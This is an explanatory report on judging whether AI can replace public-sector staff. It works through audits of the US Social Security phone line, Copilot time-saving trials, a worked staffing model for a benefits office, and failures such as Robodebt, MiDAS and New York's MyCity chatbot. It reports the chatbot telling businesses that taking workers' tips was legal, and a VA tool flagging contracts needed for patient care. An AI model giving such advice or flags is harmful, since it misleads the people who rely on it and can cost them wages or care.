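### The Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) improved its national phone line in 2025, but it changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much automation contributed. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit requested by Senator Elizabeth Warren, covers October 2024 to September 2025. Automation, including a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before.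 The average speed of answer, meaning the time callers wait on hold for an employee, peaked at 30 minutes in January and fell to 7 in September. The auditors recalculated the published figures and found them accurate.

The average speed of answer leaves out most of the waiting, however. Callers who face a wait of more than five minutes can ask for a callback, and those who accept the first offer count as having waited zero minutes. In fact they waited 109 minutes on average. About 23.8 million callers got a callback, while 9.3 million stayed on hold for an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The average wait for everyone who reached an employee was therefore about

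(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes

The published average for the year was about 16 minutes. A similar calculation from the audit's monthly figures still shows an improvement, with the average wait falling from about 137 minutes in January to 46 in September.

The audit also sets the monthly figures beside the number of employees available to answer the phones:

| Month | Callers served | Average speed of answer | Phone staff |
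|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 4.2 million | 15.9 minutes | 4,642 |
| January 2025 | 7.1 million | 29.7 minutes | 4,518 |
| March 2025 | 7.7 million | 19.7 minutes | 4,361 |
| May 2025 | 5.1 million | 11.6 minutes | 4,099 |
| June 2025 | 4.9 million | 13.3 minutes | 4,052 |
| July 2025 | 5.3 million | 7.5 minutes | 5,032 |
| September 2025 | 5.1 million | 7.0 minutes | 4,899 |

From January to May, the average wait for an answer fell by 61%, although the line lost 9% of its staff. This is the audit's best evidence that the new technology helped. But a change in benefit law had caused a rush of calls early in the year, and by May the line was serving 28% fewer callers than in January. In March, the line also gave a busy message to 29% of callers who wanted an employee, which shortened the queue for everyone else. A trial that ran only in November would have missed the early-year rush.

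In July the agency began moving about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, and the average time to answer a call fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes within a month. By September the phone line had more staff than it did the previous autumn. The auditors credit both the new phone platform and the extra staff, which seems right, but they had no way to separate the effects of the two.

The yearly totals also suggest that most of the automated calls were ones employees would not have answered anyway, for instance because the caller would have hung up or got a busy signal. The agency served 67.8 million callers, 65% more than the year before, which implies about 41 million in the earlier year. Subtracting the automated calls leaves about 37.5 million handled by employees in the earlier year and 33.1 million in the later one. Automation therefore handled about 31 million more calls, while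 employees handled only about 4 million fewer. The auditors didn't check the earlier year's figures, and for several months the agency counted each automated response as a separate call, so the real increase may be smaller.

The service has kept improving since then. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the average speed of answer for the following year was 5.6 minutes, automation handled 40% of calls, and nobody got a busy signal in the last six months. But the agency had changed the staffing again. In a letter from the office of Rep. Scanlon, members of Congress complained that the agency had reassigned employees from disability, technology and other units to help with the phone line in February 2026.

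The agency could have learned much more by randomly assigning half of callers to the new automated service and half to the old menu for a few weeks, with the same employees serving both groups. Comparing how many callers in each group still needed an employee would have shown how much work automation took over.

### What to measure for claimants

In a survey of callers to the phone line, 87% of respondents said their first contact had resolved their problem. But the survey went only to people who had spoken to an employee. Callers who had dealt only with automation could use a general feedback form on the website. The benefits office should ask a random sample of claimants in both groups, including those who never dealt with a person, whether their problem was resolved. It should also check their files two months later, because people don't always know that a decision about them is wrong.

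Counting repeat contacts is a useful check on these answers. A caller who gets a useless automated reply and tries again the next day may count as two callers served. The office should link each contact to a claimant and record how many people get in touch again, by any route, about the same matter within 30 days.

About 25 million calls to Social Security ended without service in the year of the audit. Some callers hung up, some missed their callback, and some never got one because the agency cancels callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day. The published averages leave out the time all these callers spent waiting. The benefits office should count the claimants in each group who gave up, either by withdrawing or by no longer answering letters, and ring some of them to ask why. If 5% of the agent's claimants gave up and 3% of the examiners' did, about 2,240 more people a year would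 drop out of the agent's 112,000 claims than if examiners had handled them, even if every decision the agent finished was correct.

Appeals take longer to show up. The office should record how many claimants appeal and how many win. Few appeals may mean the decisions are good, or that claimants don't understand the decision letter well enough to appeal. To find out which, experts can re-decide a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

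The office should measure speed as the time to a correct outcome. Suppose the agent decides claims in one day, wrongly refuses 2.5% of them, and each wrong refusal takes another 120 days to put right. Its average is 1 + 0.025 × 120 = 4 days. Examiners who take ten days and wrongly refuse 1.5% average 11.8 days. The agent is much faster on average, but over 112,000 claims, 2,800 people would wait about four months, compared with 1,680 under the examiners. The office should therefore report the number of very long waits alongside the average.

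The last thing to measure is the *effect on other offices*. The Social Security auditors didn't examine what happened in the field offices that lent their staff to the phones. The agency's management told them it had found no major problems there. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) states that field office waits fell by nearly 30% and that visitors with an appointment waited six minutes. But employees in WBHM's *Efforts to shrink Social Security's phone wait times are putting a strain elsewhere* said the reassignments were making people wait longer for other services.

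Both accounts may be true, because the six-minute wait is counted from when a visitor arrives at the office. In *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a critical analysis from the think tank CBPP, Romig and O'Connor (2026) report that more than half of the retirees and survivors who wanted to apply for benefits in August 2025 had to wait longer than a month to be seen. They also cite a backlog of 12 million unprocessed transactions in local offices. Neither figure proves that the phone line was the cause, since the whole agency had lost staff. Starting several months before the trial, the benefits office should record the queues at its phone line, its appeals team and any office that lends it staff, so that it can tell whether the trial causes delays.

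## Working out how many posts the system can replace

By the end of a live trial, the benefits office knows how many claims the agent completes and how long examiners spend on the rest. The finance ministry wants to know how many posts the agent can replace. The office can work this out from the trial results using only arithmetic, but most published calculations of time saved by AI stop well before that step.

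### Minutes that don't add up to posts

The best-known figure for time saved is 26 minutes a day, the average reported in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British officials tried Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook.

If all 100 examiners at the invented office saved 26 minutes of a 7.5-hour day, the office would gain about 9,200 hours a year, the working time of nearly six people. The savings would come a few minutes at a time, but the office could still use them if everyone took the next claim from a shared queue, since examiners who finished sooner would take more claims. That doesn't work in a ministry where officials do different jobs, such as drafting speeches or negotiating fishing quotas. The French government inspectors Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues (2026), in *The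 roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, describe the savings from general-purpose assistants as real but diffuse.

The size of the British saving is also unclear, because users estimated it and nobody timed any work. In a survey towards the end of the trial, users chose a range for their daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Of the 20,000 licence holders, 7,115 replied. If the others had saved nothing, the average across all licence holders would be nine minutes a day. That is surely too low, but the people who replied were probably keener than the rest. Only 2% of them never used Copilot, while about 20% of all licence holders did not use it in a typical month.

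The Government Digital Service could not establish what people did with the time Microsoft Copilot saved them. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would let officials concentrate on faster, more personal support, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work*. That may be the best use of the time, but the government still pays officials for it.

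DWP (2026), a later evaluation from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, has a better design because it compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. It estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day, after adjusting for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. But the savings are still self-reported, and licences went to staff who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them. Users mostly spent the saved time on other work, such as planning and project delivery. The trial also excluded frontline staff, so it provides little evidence about people who decide benefit claims.

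### The French and American figures

The savings of 12% on writing and 16% on summarising that The Straits Times reported for the French assistant came from a very small timed test. In *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), DITP, the government's public transformation directorate, tested the assistant with about 30 volunteers from two ministries. Each volunteer answered a chain of emails and summarised a six-page document, using the assistant for only one of the two tasks. The email task took 19 minutes with the assistant and 21 without, and the summary took 28 instead of 33. Independent markers also gave the assisted work about a point more out of 20.

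The 12% amounts to two and a half minutes on one email. DITP warns against generalising the results to all public employees. In its wider survey, 66% of users thought the assistant saved them time, but about half of those put the saving at less than an hour a week. One manager said it generally saved no time for managers, who have to validate everything. If ten officials write faster and their manager reads more drafts, a survey of the ten will overstate the team's gain. The evaluation also lists an "intensification debt", its term for saved time leading to higher expectations and more work.

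A much larger number comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government. Nextgov's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* reports that the GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, told a conference in 2026 that about 70% of employees regularly use AI. He said this equates to about 400,000 hours of automation. He counted another 500,000 hours from work that employees had said the agency could drop or simplify.

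The two figures total 900,000 hours, or more than 560 posts at 1,600 hours each, but more than half of those hours come from employees' suggestions, which may not involve AI. Lynch gave no method for either number. The word "equates" may mean that someone multiplied the number of users by an assumed saving. It is also unclear whether the hours are per year and whether anyone subtracted the time spent checking the output. Nobody can confirm the claim from the agency's payroll either, because the GSA has cut staff for other reasons.

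### A pilot and a restructuring in one department

Britain's Department for Business and Trade took part in the same Copilot trial as the other ministries but looked more closely at the savings. For its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 licence holders kept a diary for a week. They recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. If they didn't use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts counted the time as a loss.

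| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction removes more than half of the total saving. Some of the extra tasks may have been worth doing, but they add hours, so a staffing calculation should subtract them. Multiplying the corrected savings by the number of tasks in the diaries gives about two hours per person per week, or roughly 25 minutes a day. This is close to the 26 minutes in the larger survey.

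Even so, the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it. Some users said they spent the time on training or a lunchtime walk. The department says that productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation and that little data was collected on it, so the evaluation may have missed a gain.

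The analysts also watched 11 people work. Copilot users summarised reports better, and in 13 minutes instead of 42. But they took 25 minutes over a spreadsheet task that others finished in 21, and got worse results, although users had recorded time savings on data analysis in the diaries. With so few people, this could easily be due to differences in skill.

Three months after the evaluation came out, the civil service union PCS said the department planned to cut its posts from 8,000 to 6,500 (Dunton, 2025, *DBT’s plans for 1,500 job cuts and office closures dubbed ‘irrational’*). Export support is among the services affected. Newman (2026) writes in *Technology cannot replace trust* that the department will keep only a "skeleton staff" of trade advisers for small firms in England, as part of a change built around digital and AI-enabled services. Newman is a former trade adviser who now works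 for another union, the FDA, so this is one side's account.

The Copilot results can't justify cuts on that scale. If all 8,000 employees saved 26 minutes a day and the department could put every minute to use, it would gain the time of about 460 people, less than a third of the 1,500. Neither article names an AI system that has taken over the advisers' work. The plan followed a tight spending review, which seems a likelier explanation for its size. A government can reasonably decide to stop paying for personal advice to exporters, but it shouldn't record the saving as a gain from AI, because it is buying less advice.

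The outcome will be hard to check from staff totals. In a written answer, *Department for Business and Trade* (Bryant, 2025), the minister said that reductions in export teams would continue throughout 2026. In July 2026 the government broke up its science and technology ministry, and according to the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) there is now a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Its headcount will reflect both the cuts and the arrival of staff from elsewhere. It would be more informative to count the firms that get export advice and how many of them go on to export.

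### From 80 posts to 31

A vendor tells the benefits office that its agent can handle 80% of claims and therefore replace 80 of the 100 examiners. Suppose the live trial shows that the agent completes 120,000 of the 160,000 routine claims, a little better than the 112,000 in the supplier's original promise. The number of posts depends on the residual work:

| Work left for staff | Calculation | Hours a year |
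|---|---|---|
| Routine claims the agent escalates | 40,000 × 0.6 | 24,000 |
| Complex claims | 40,000 × 1.5 | 60,000 |
| Other duties | – | 20,000 |
| Checking 5% of the agent's claims | 6,000 × 0.5 | 3,000 |
| Correcting extra errors | 1,200 × 3 | 3,600 |
| Total | | 110,600 |

An escalated claim takes 0.6 hours instead of the usual 0.5 because it tends to be harder than average and the examiner has to read what the agent has already done. The 1,200 extra errors are 1% of the agent's claims, the most that the one-point margin allows. Each takes three hours to fix because someone has to reopen the file, recalculate the benefit, write to the claimant and correct the payment. The time spent fixing errors that examiners would have made anyway is already counted under other duties.

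At 1,600 hours per examiner, 110,600 hours of work requires 69.1 posts. With 69 examiners the office would be 200 hours short, which a little overtime can cover, so the office can cut 31 posts.

Most of the difference between 80 and 31 posts comes from work the agent doesn't do, rather than from its mistakes. Routine claims occupy only 50 of the 80 examiners, and the agent completes three quarters of those claims, which is the work of 37.5 posts. The extra time on escalated claims then takes up 2.5 of those posts, checks take up almost two, and corrections a little over two, which leaves 31.

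A low figure for corrections can mean that errors are going unnoticed. The 5% check would find only about 60 of the 1,200 extra errors, and the rest come to light only if claimants complain or appeal. When a claimant does neither, the office saves three hours of correction work, but the claimant goes without the money. The office should therefore estimate the number of errors from its random checks and budget for correcting all of them, even if last year's staff corrected far fewer.

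The figure of 31 posts is also correct only if all the examiners share one pool of work. If they sat in 25 local branches of four people, each branch would need 2.8 examiners, which in practice means three. The office would then need 75 people and could cut only 25 posts. Part-time contracts or sending claims electronically between branches would reduce this six-post difference.

### Which assumption matters most

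Some of the figures in the calculation will turn out wrong. The table shows, for each figure, how many more posts the office needs if that figure is 10% worse than expected and the others stay the same.

| What changes by 10% | Extra hours | Extra posts |
|---|---|---|
| More claims arrive | 9,060 | 5.7 |
| The agent completes fewer claims | 6,540 | 4.1 |
| Complex claims take longer | 6,000 | 3.8 |
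| Escalated claims take longer | 2,400 | 1.5 |
| The agent makes more extra errors | 360 | 0.2 |
| Examiners check more claims | 300 | 0.2 |

The number of claims matters most, although it has nothing to do with how good the agent is. With 10% more claims in the same mix, the office needs 119,660 hours, or 75 posts, and only 25 can go. (Without the agent it would need 109 examiners, so the agent is actually worth more when demand rises. But the office can only cut the posts it has.)

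The third row is easy to overlook because the agent doesn't handle complex claims. Examiners who used to alternate between easy and hard claims would spend nearly the whole day on hard ones, and may well slow down. This can show up only in the later stages of the trial, once the agent takes a large share of the routine work. If the first three assumptions all turn out 10% worse, the office needs about 83 examiners and can cut 17 posts.

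Errors do the most harm to claimants but have little effect on staffing. If the extra errors tripled to 3,600, well beyond the margin, the office would need only 4.5 more posts. A planner who looked only at hours might accept that, so the limit on errors has to be separate from the staffing calculation.

Checking makes little difference in the table only because a 10% change is so small. If a court or a new law required an examiner to work through every claim the agent decides, at half an hour each, checking would take 60,000 hours instead of 3,000. The office would then need 105 examiners, more than it has today.

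All these figures are averages over a year, but claims don't arrive evenly. In a month with 20% more claims than usual, the office would need about 11 examiners in addition to the 69. It could ask for overtime or let the queue grow for a while, but it would have fewer people to share the extra work than when it had 100 examiners.

### When AI brings in more claims

Claimants can use AI as well. Some people who are entitled to a benefit give up because they have to find out whether they qualify, fill in the form, collect the documents and answer repeated questions. An AI system can help with each of these steps, so more people claim. A better service can also increase claims, even when claimants don't use AI. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* mentions that reports to the city of Boston rose by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services. An office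 whose agent answers within a day might attract claims from people who used to think claiming wasn't worth the wait.

Schmitz and colleagues found their 84 cases in 11 countries by having AI models list 2,288 services in 12 countries that might be affected. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, demand had visibly changed, and an official or reputable source attributed the change to AI. Government officials made that attribution in 58 of the 84 cases. Nine of the 84 cases concern benefits and social protection. Only 25 include figures for the number of requests, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. This is good evidence that officials in many countries see the problem, but an office can't use it to estimate how many more claims to expect.

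The cases do show that counting claims isn't enough. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50 (both happened in 42). Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. If AI-written claims raised so many legal points that 8,000 of the benefits office's routine claims, one in 20, became complex, the office would need 76 examiners even if it received no extra claims. That is slightly more than it would need if the number of claims rose by 10%.

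If claims rose by 55%, as the caseload did at some German social courts in 2025, the benefits office would need 160,430 hours even with the agent, so it would have to keep all 100 examiners.

That is an extreme case. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate and don't expect government services to collapse. They think the risk is highest where a successful request is worth a lot of money and a complicated procedure previously discouraged people from making one. Disability benefits fit this better than a simple allowance with a one-page form. Governments have also responded to the surges. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, though these mostly handle a single step.

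A benefits office has fewer ways to hold demand down than most services. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, and some of the new claimants will be people who were entitled all along. They should not count as a failure of the plan, but someone still has to decide their claims. The office can look in its own records for early signs of rising demand, such as longer letters, more appeals against small decisions, or a rise in first-time claimants with no change in unemployment. It should also calculate how many posts the system can replace at several levels of demand. If it publishes only the figure for last year's caseload, 31 posts, the finance ministry will treat that figure as a promise.

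### Software and transition costs

The calculation so far compares only staff hours and treats the agent as free. Cunéo and colleagues found that the costs of AI in French public bodies are hard to estimate, often exceed the forecast and mostly recur every year. MAREVA 2, the French state's standard method for judging digital projects, leaves out indirect costs and the system's full life cycle. Public bodies also have expenses that many companies can avoid or reduce, such as connecting AI to very old databases and keeping sensitive data on trusted servers.

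Suppose each post at the benefits office costs €60,000 a year, so 31 posts cost €1.86 million. The supplier charges €4 for each routine claim the agent works on, including the 40,000 it hands back, or €640,000 a year in total. The office also needs two specialists, at a total of €120,000 a year, to update the agent's instructions when benefit rules change, test new versions and read its records, so the payroll shrinks by 29 people rather than 31. The yearly saving is €1.1 million, or about 60% of what the 31 posts cost.

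Before that, the office has to pay for the change itself. The test on closed claims alone can take 7,100 hours, more than four people work in a year. The office also has to fund connections to other databases, the live trial, training, and redundancy payments or retraining for staff who lose their posts. The Government Digital Service found that even a writing assistant needed training and a good deal of encouragement before people used it. Cunéo and colleagues report that gains appear only after a period of learning and adjustment, during which the office pays for both the software and nearly all of its examiners.

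If these one-off costs come to €2.4 million, the office recovers them in a little over two years. If they are 50% higher, it takes more than three. With 10% more claims, the supplier's bill rises and the office can cut only 25 posts, so the saving on today's budget falls to about €680,000 a year and the original €2.4 million takes three and a half years to recover. Counting only the salaries of 31 examiners would have given a payback period of less than 16 months.

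## What happened where systems fell short or staff left first

The staffing calculation for the benefits office depends on tests that take about a year and a half, and a government in a hurry may be tempted to skip them. Michigan, Australia and New York City relied on software that nobody had checked properly. Two large American agencies lost much of their staff before any software was ready to take over the work.

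These cases can't show how often government automation fails. They are well documented because a court, an auditor or a reporter investigated them, and software that works doesn't prompt an inquiry. The American tax agency had 126 AI projects in June 2025, 49 of them in operation, according to The Washington Times (2026). About half were too sensitive or too early to list publicly, so an outsider would struggle to find the successes among them. Trelleborg's welfare software is one of the few successes that became well known, but nobody measured its errors.

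The systems are also older than those an agency could buy today. Two followed fixed rules, and the others used AI models that were weak by current standards. Their mistakes are poor evidence of what current AI can do, but the reasons nobody caught the mistakes in time are less outdated.

### Two systems that averaged people's income

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a system that was supposed to catch benefit fraud faster and with fewer staff. The agency reportedly laid off about a third of its employees around the same time. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants no longer used. If someone didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The claimant then owed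 the disputed money plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

The agency later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and concluded that 85% were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 20 findings would have contained about 17 mistakes, and two experienced examiners could have discovered this in a few days, before the first penalty went out. Employees had taken some part in roughly 22,600 other findings, and 44% of those were wrong, so agencies can't assume that staff approval will catch errors.

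Part of the problem was that MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, because employers reported wages quarterly while eligibility for benefits depends on weekly earnings. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, did the same with yearly income. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Spread over 26 fortnights, the year's income of A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 each. The claimant then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, although each declaration was true.

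The Australian government expected Robodebt to recover well over A$1 billion. Previously, staff had asked employers for payslips and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The government then automated the checks and left claimants to find their old payslips, and the number rose to about 20,000 a week. It demanded A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people on this basis, and later had to repay the roughly A$750 million it collected. Two mothers told the royal commission into the scheme that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

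Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on income averages alone. An agency that had its lawyers mark every task in the job inventory, and followed their advice, would have stopped Robodebt without needing a test. A test on closed cases would also have exposed the flaw, but only if the sample included enough people whose earnings varied during the year. Averaging gives the correct answer for people with steady earnings, so a sample made up mostly of them could have made Robodebt look accurate.

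### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. When reporters tested it in 2024, it suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

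The city left the chatbot running. In a recording described by The Markup (2024), the co-founder of a company that had worked on the chatbot advised people to be careful with new technology but to "expect some bumps". Eric Adams, then the mayor, promised to fix the problems. The city improved some answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal advice, although people were using the chatbot to find out what the law requires. In March 2025 the city extended it to questions about city services in general.

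The city's comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, asked what testing had taken place. The technology office handed over a one-page summary of a 2023 test, according to the comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The summary had too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

The auditors found such answers easily. The chatbot said it had no information on how a business should dispose of its rubbish, but gave a detailed answer when asked the same question again. It couldn't help with a "summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but could when the auditors put the words in the usual order. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" affected the result. People still learning English would suffer most from this sensitivity to wording, which a test that reworded a few hundred questions would have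 revealed.

The technology office maintained that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate, based on a count of "recorded" prompts. When the auditors used all the questions people had asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. Both versions leave out answers that the office itself had classed as having "room for improvement".

The two sides also disagreed about how satisfied users were. People asked about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors put dissatisfaction at 71% (50 of 70), while the technology office put negative feedback at about 2% of all responses. Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong. Annoyed users are more likely to rate an answer, and a shopkeeper may be happy with a confident answer about the law without knowing it is wrong.

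The audit has a political side, since the comptroller, Brad Lander, had run for mayor that year. The technology office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, but the office's own reports had found similar faults. In one, staff found that the chatbot hadn't answered 23 of 48 questions it should have been able to answer. The city seems to have limited what the chatbot would discuss after its wrong answers in 2024, and this may have caused some of the refusals. A buyer should therefore measure wrong answers and refusals together, since a supplier can easily reduce one by increasing the other.

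Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and said cutting it could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Building its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. If people always used it as much as they did in the summer of 2025, it answered about 32,000 questions in total, so the foundations cost almost $19 per question.

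The chatbot doesn't seem to have replaced any city employees. The wider MyCity programme, on which the city spent more than $100 million, was supposed to reduce the workload of staff who process applications for benefits. Its childcare portal moved a paper form online, but 65,369 of the 140,760 applications it had received by October 2025, or 46%, came from people who weren't eligible. The form doesn't warn parents whose income is too high or whose child is too old, so staff have to deal with those applications too. The technology office argued that state law leaves eligibility decisions to the social services authorities. The auditors replied that the form could warn parents without deciding whether they're eligible, which seems right.

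City lawyers could have written 100 common questions with correct answers in a week or two. If the technology office had then asked the chatbot each question in five different wordings, it would have had a usable estimate of the error rate before the launch. A chatbot built on a current model would probably do much better on the same questions, and the city could easily check this if it had kept them.

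### An AI tool for cancelling veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans, had at least 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the review from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk. The news organisation ProPublica found that Lavingia had no experience of government or health care and finished the first version of an AI tool for the review on the second day. The tool was meant to identify contracts the department could do without, which Lavingia labelled "munchable".

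The tool first used an AI model to extract basic facts from each contract, such as its number and value. The model then judged whether the contract was munchable, based mainly on whether the service directly supported patient care and whether the department's own staff could do the work. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or a few pages, because Lavingia had to use an older model that the department already had under contract. ProPublica notes in an analysis of the tool's instructions that OpenAI's models could by then process more than 50 times as much text.

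The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked several contracts for internet service, which hospitals need, and one for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. It marked the lift contract even though it had found none of the facts it was searching for.

A few simple checks would have caught most of this. The 1,100 misread values add up to more than $37 billion, which should have made anyone in the finance department suspicious. A program could also have compared each value with the government's public spending database. To test the tool's judgement, contracting officers could have assessed 200 random contracts, including both ones it had marked and ones it hadn't, without seeing its answers. The ceiling lift contract shows why a test needs some cases that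 are impossible to decide.

The people who adjusted the tool mostly worried about contracts it failed to mark. ProPublica found that every clarification in the instructions that addressed past errors concerned this mistake. Lavingia thought one of these clarifications was added because a colleague at DOGE found the tool not aggressive enough. Correcting only one kind of error tends to produce more of the other, and setting a separate limit for each kind would have revealed this.

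Lavingia didn't present the tool as a substitute for human judgement, and told ProPublica: "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The department likewise said its staff reviewed each contract several times before cancelling it. How much protection these reviews gave depends on how much time staff had. An official with six hours to review 300 contracts would have 72 seconds for each. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the department's inspector general found the reviews rushed but generally in line with the requirements for ending contracts.

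Two senators had asked for that investigation in June 2025 and wanted it to cover the use of AI too (Government Executive, 2025). The inspector general examined 2,210 contracts and parts of contracts, and the department ended 435 of them, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). It reinstated or never ended the other 1,775, about 80%. Officials may have considered cancelling many of those and decided against it, which would be good evidence that the staff reviews worked. But these contracts were not necessarily the ones the AI tool had marked, so the 80% can't be used as the tool's error rate.

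The harm the tool did is hard to establish, because outsiders can't tell which contracts the department would have cancelled without it. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts from the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Officials said that the cancellations had no negative impact. The number of cancellations is also disputed. Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655, according to ProPublica, perhaps using a broader definition than the inspector general. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) puts the value of the cancelled contracts at $1.1 billion, far below the $120.9 billion that the department first reported. The inflated total may be unrelated to the AI tool's misreading of contract values.

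The tool also did not account for staffing. It marked more than 500 contracts on the grounds that employees could easily take over the work. At the time, the department had a hiring freeze, and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of the department's nearly 500,000 employees. An estimate of the hours needed to do that work in-house would have shown that fewer employees would have more to do.

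### A bank that reversed its job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its phone lines. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. After the union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal, the bank dropped the cuts in August and apologised. It admitted it had not considered everything relevant before declaring the jobs redundant.

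Even if the bank was right that it received 2,000 fewer calls a week, that didn't justify cutting 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so each of those calls would have had to take more than 50 minutes. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 fewer calls save about 333 hours, the work of nine people. Some of the 45 may have had other duties, but a fall in calls was no reason to cut those.

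The bank could have avoided the embarrassment by counting the calls that reached its staff for a few months before and after it introduced the bot, preferably with a randomly chosen group of callers who went straight to staff. The bot may have handled simple calls well even though the bank reversed its decision, while the total number of calls rose for other reasons. Because the bank changed its mind within about a month, it could offer the 45 employees their jobs back while they still knew how to do them.

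### The Public Buildings Service

The Public Buildings Service, part of the General Services Administration, manages about 8,500 properties for the US government. Its staff fell by about 45%, from almost 5,700 in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025. *Federal Real Property* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the service had not worked out beforehand which staff it would need. Managers said the reorganisation would make service more consistent and reduce duplication, but by December 2025 they had no way to measure whether it had.

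No AI system had passed or failed a test before these people left. The cuts followed the administration's instructions to shrink agencies, so their effects are evidence of what happens when an office loses capacity, but they provide hardly any evidence about AI. The automation the agency claims is also far too small to make up for the loss. Its deputy administrator described 400,000 hours of automation across the whole General Services Administration, which equals the work of 250 people, less than a tenth of the roughly 2,600 who left this one bureau.

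Cutting staff by 45%, as the Dutch plan also allows in parts of government, doesn't by itself reduce the work. A Public Buildings Service employee told the magazine Government Executive that the bureau had lost nearly half its workforce "but retained 100% of the work". Managers had at one point wanted to cut 63%.

The bureau had little control over who left, because it offered every employee the chance to resign with pay. About a third of the staff who handle the sale and disposal of buildings left, although selling buildings was one of the government's main aims. The audit office describes how losing a few specialists can delay a whole process. Before an agency can give up an office it no longer needs, a cost estimator must work out the cost of making the space fit for a new tenant. With fewer estimators, one agency had to wait longer to hand back its space. A job inventory would have shown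 how much depended on the estimators.

In September 2025 the bureau withdrew layoff notices for 392 employees. In April 2026 it told staff it wanted to hire 400 people within six months, and it later advertised 142 vacancies in one notice, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce*. Hiring 400 people would replace about 15% of those who had left, or less if existing employees fill some of the jobs. Several employees told the magazine that the hiring was meant to repair the damage from the cuts.

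The bureau hasn't tried to refill most of the posts, so the hiring doesn't prove that the whole cut was a mistake. Some of the complaints are also older than the cuts. Government agencies that rent space from the bureau told the auditors they had long struggled to get updates on delayed projects, and one said it had felt like dealing with 11 different organisations, one for each region. The auditors spoke to only five of more than 100 such agencies.

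The bureau's regular survey of these agencies' satisfaction would have provided better evidence, but managers paused it in 2025 and planned to restart it only in December, after most of the staff had gone. They had no continuous record of service before, during and after the cuts. Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* reports that the General Services Administration accepted the auditors' recommendations and has since set new performance goals.

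### The tax agency's 2026 season

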